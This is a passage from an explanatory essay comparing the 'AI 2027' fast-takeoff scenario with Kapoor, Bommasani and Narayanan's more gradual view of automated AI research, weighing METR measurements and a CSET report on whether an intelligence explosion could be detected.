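*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of the opposite case. In it, a leading company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027. AI systems with superhuman research ability follow later that year, and superintelligence soon after. AI progresses from programming to research partly by acquiring research taste through training and partly by running fast automated experiments, which make up for weaker judgement. The project's model from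 late 2025 put full automation of coding years later than the scenario had, but kept the same sequence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question that chain. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and point out that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement cover only verifiable tasks. Their main evidence is the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, and they plan to repeat those tests regularly with better models.

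They also disagree about what would follow. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence transforms the world within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues expect even highly capable AI to change the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. AI may find drugs much faster, for instance, but someone still has to test them, and faster testing may require new methods and rules. This disagreement is separate from the first, because AI could completely automate its own development and still take decades to change hospitals.

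The evidence so far fits both forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and double its pace by about the end of the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, though it covers all progress in the models, not only progress from better algorithms. But Kapoor and colleagues also expected rapid gains on well-specified tasks, and METR measured those gains. The evidence will not favor one forecast over the other until someone can measure whether AI is making good decisions about what to research.

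*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing data isn't enough to determine how automated research will develop, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from what AI companies choose to release. They could make this question easier to resolve by recording whether a person or an AI made each research decision, and later reporting how often the people and the AI were right.
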